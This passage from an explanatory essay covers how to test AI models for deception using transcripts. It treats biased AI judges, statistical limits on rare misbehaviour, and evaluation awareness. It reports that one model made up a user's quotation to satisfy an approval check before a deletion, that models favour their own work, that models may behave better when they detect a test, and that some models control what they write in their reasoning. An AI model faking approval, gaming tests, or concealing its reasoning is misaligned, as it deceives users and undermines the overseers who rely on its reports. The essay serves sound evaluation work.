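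A second AI tool, built to detect personality in text, also rated both chatbots as introverted. It was trained on Reddit comments by 7,134 introverts and only 1,920 extroverts, which may have biased it. A researcher who had used only these two tools might have taken their agreement as confirmation that the chatbots were introverted. The models were small or old by current standards, and explaining a poem gives a chatbot little chance to be sociable, so newer models might judge more accurately from richer material.

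AI judges also share some of the human tastes that distort preference votes. In one set of votes that Findeis and colleagues examined, GPT-4-Turbo favoured formal language and structured formatting more than any of four groups of human voters did. Its preference for formal language had a strength of .17, compared with .10 to .13 for the human groups. Such a judge could score a well-presented lie above a clumsy but truthful answer.

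A model can also be biased when it judges itself or a closely related model. The research group Epoch AI found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that models preferred their own output to better human work. That result concerns the quality of work, but a model that overrates its own work may also overlook its own faults. Anthropic tested for this bias directly and found that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them.

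More thorough reasoning can reduce this bias. Gupta and colleagues asked models to choose the best of several options, one of which was supposedly the model's own work. When Claude Sonnet 4 could reason at greater length, it chose its own option less often, mostly because it recognised the conflict of interest and declined to judge.

Asking several AI judges helps only if they don't all make the same mistake, as the colleagues who overrated Owen did. In Gupta and colleagues' check, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with each other more closely than any other pair of judges. Some of that agreement probably reflects accuracy, since both matched the human scores best, but two models from one company may also share training data and assumptions. A tester would do better to use judges from different developers and to include some transcripts whose correct score she already knows. Anthropic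 recommends reading transcripts carefully as well as tracking the scores, and a person who did so could have noticed the emojis.

### What 3,000 clean transcripts prove

Even a perfect judge can find only what the transcripts contain. Suppose a tester reads 3,000 transcripts that fairly represent a model's ordinary conversations, and finds no deception in any of them. If the model deceives users in a proportion p of conversations, the chance of this result is

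(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

If a model deceived users in 1 conversation in 1,000, a tester who read 3,000 transcripts would have about a 5% chance of finding no deception. A tester who finds none can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the model deceives users in no more than about 1 conversation in 1,000. At a million conversations a day, that could still mean about 1,000 deceptions a day. As a rule of thumb, the highest plausible rate is 3 divided by the number of transcripts read, provided none contains deception.

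| Clean transcripts | Highest plausible rate | Possible cases a day in a million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| **100** | 1 in 34 | 30,000 |
| **3,000** | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| **30,000** | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| **3,000,000** | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

The true rate may be much lower, or zero. But these figures assume that the judge notices every deception. If it misses a third of them, 3,000 clean transcripts provide only as much evidence as 2,000 would from a judge that missed none, and the possible number of deceptions rises to about 1,500 a day.

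Anthropic found an example of such rare behaviour while monitoring its internal use of Fable 5.1. The model was trying to delete something to free up computing power, and a safety check required the user's explicit approval. The model satisfied the check by making up a quotation from the user. Anthropic saw this kind of evasion in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the outputs it monitored. At a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, someone who read 3,000 outputs would have a 26% chance of finding a case.

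Testers are more likely to see misbehavior if they create situations that tempt a model to misbehave. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of Anthropic's method, reports one such audit of 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. Staying honest under temptation is better evidence of a model's honesty than chatting about recipes, just as returning an overpayment was better evidence than being pleasant company. But these sessions don't represent ordinary use, so applying the rule of 3 to them doesn't give a rate of misbehavior for ordinary conversations. They also cover only the temptations that somebody thought of.

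Anthropic had an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, review a draft of its assessment of Mythos 5.1. According to the review, the draft was accurate, but the audit had few scenarios for certain rare, serious behaviours. Anthropic replied that this is an inherent limitation of the method, because some behaviours are too rare for any feasible number of tests to characterise well.

### When a model notices the test

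The calculation also assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to detect that someone is testing it, undermines this assumption, because a model may behave better when the files look invented or the user sounds like a researcher.

Suppose a model recognises 95% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Then only 150 of the tester's 3,000 transcripts show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. Even if all 150 are clean, by the rule of 3 its rate of deception in real use could be as high as 2%, or 20,000 cases in a million conversations a day. A tester who didn't know the model was recognising tests might count all 3,000 clean transcripts and put the limit at 1,000 cases a day. If the model recognised every test, collecting more transcripts wouldn't help.

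One remedy is to discard transcripts in which the model seems to have noticed it was being tested. When Gupta and colleagues measured how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured its own work, they removed conversations that the AI judge had marked as unrealistic, invalid or recognised by the model as a test. The rate of favouritism rose slightly, as we would expect if the model behaved better when it noticed the test, although some of the discarded conversations were just badly designed.

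Such filtering works only if the model mentions its suspicion. Anthropic also examines models' internal activity, and in Mythos 5.1 it found awareness of tests that the model had not put into words. For its November 2026 results on the next version, Mythos 5.2, an investigator examined the internal activity behind each audit transcript and a judge scored the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the awareness was linked to a particular choice by the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts reached that score, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

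These percentages don't measure how much better or worse the model behaved as a result. The post criticises Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of this in either direction. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also lists as one of its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Researchers can also make the tests harder to recognise. Dish, an addition to Petri, runs them with the same instructions and surrounding software that a model has in real use. This removes some clues, but the auditor still has to invent a believable user and problem, and a more capable model may notice smaller flaws in them.

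Many transcripts also include the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, where a reader might find a plan to deceive or a remark about being tested. This evidence may become less useful. Mythos 5.1 was better than most earlier Claude models at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, which Anthropic takes as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models in general are becoming harder to oversee.

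Transcripts of real use avoid the problem of invented scenarios, and Anthropic used them to find the made-up quotation. But they are harder to judge than a test in which the researcher knows which two of the twelve files she damaged. Someone reading a real conversation often can't tell whether the model's account is true without asking the user or checking the files. Users may also reasonably object to strangers reading what they wrote.
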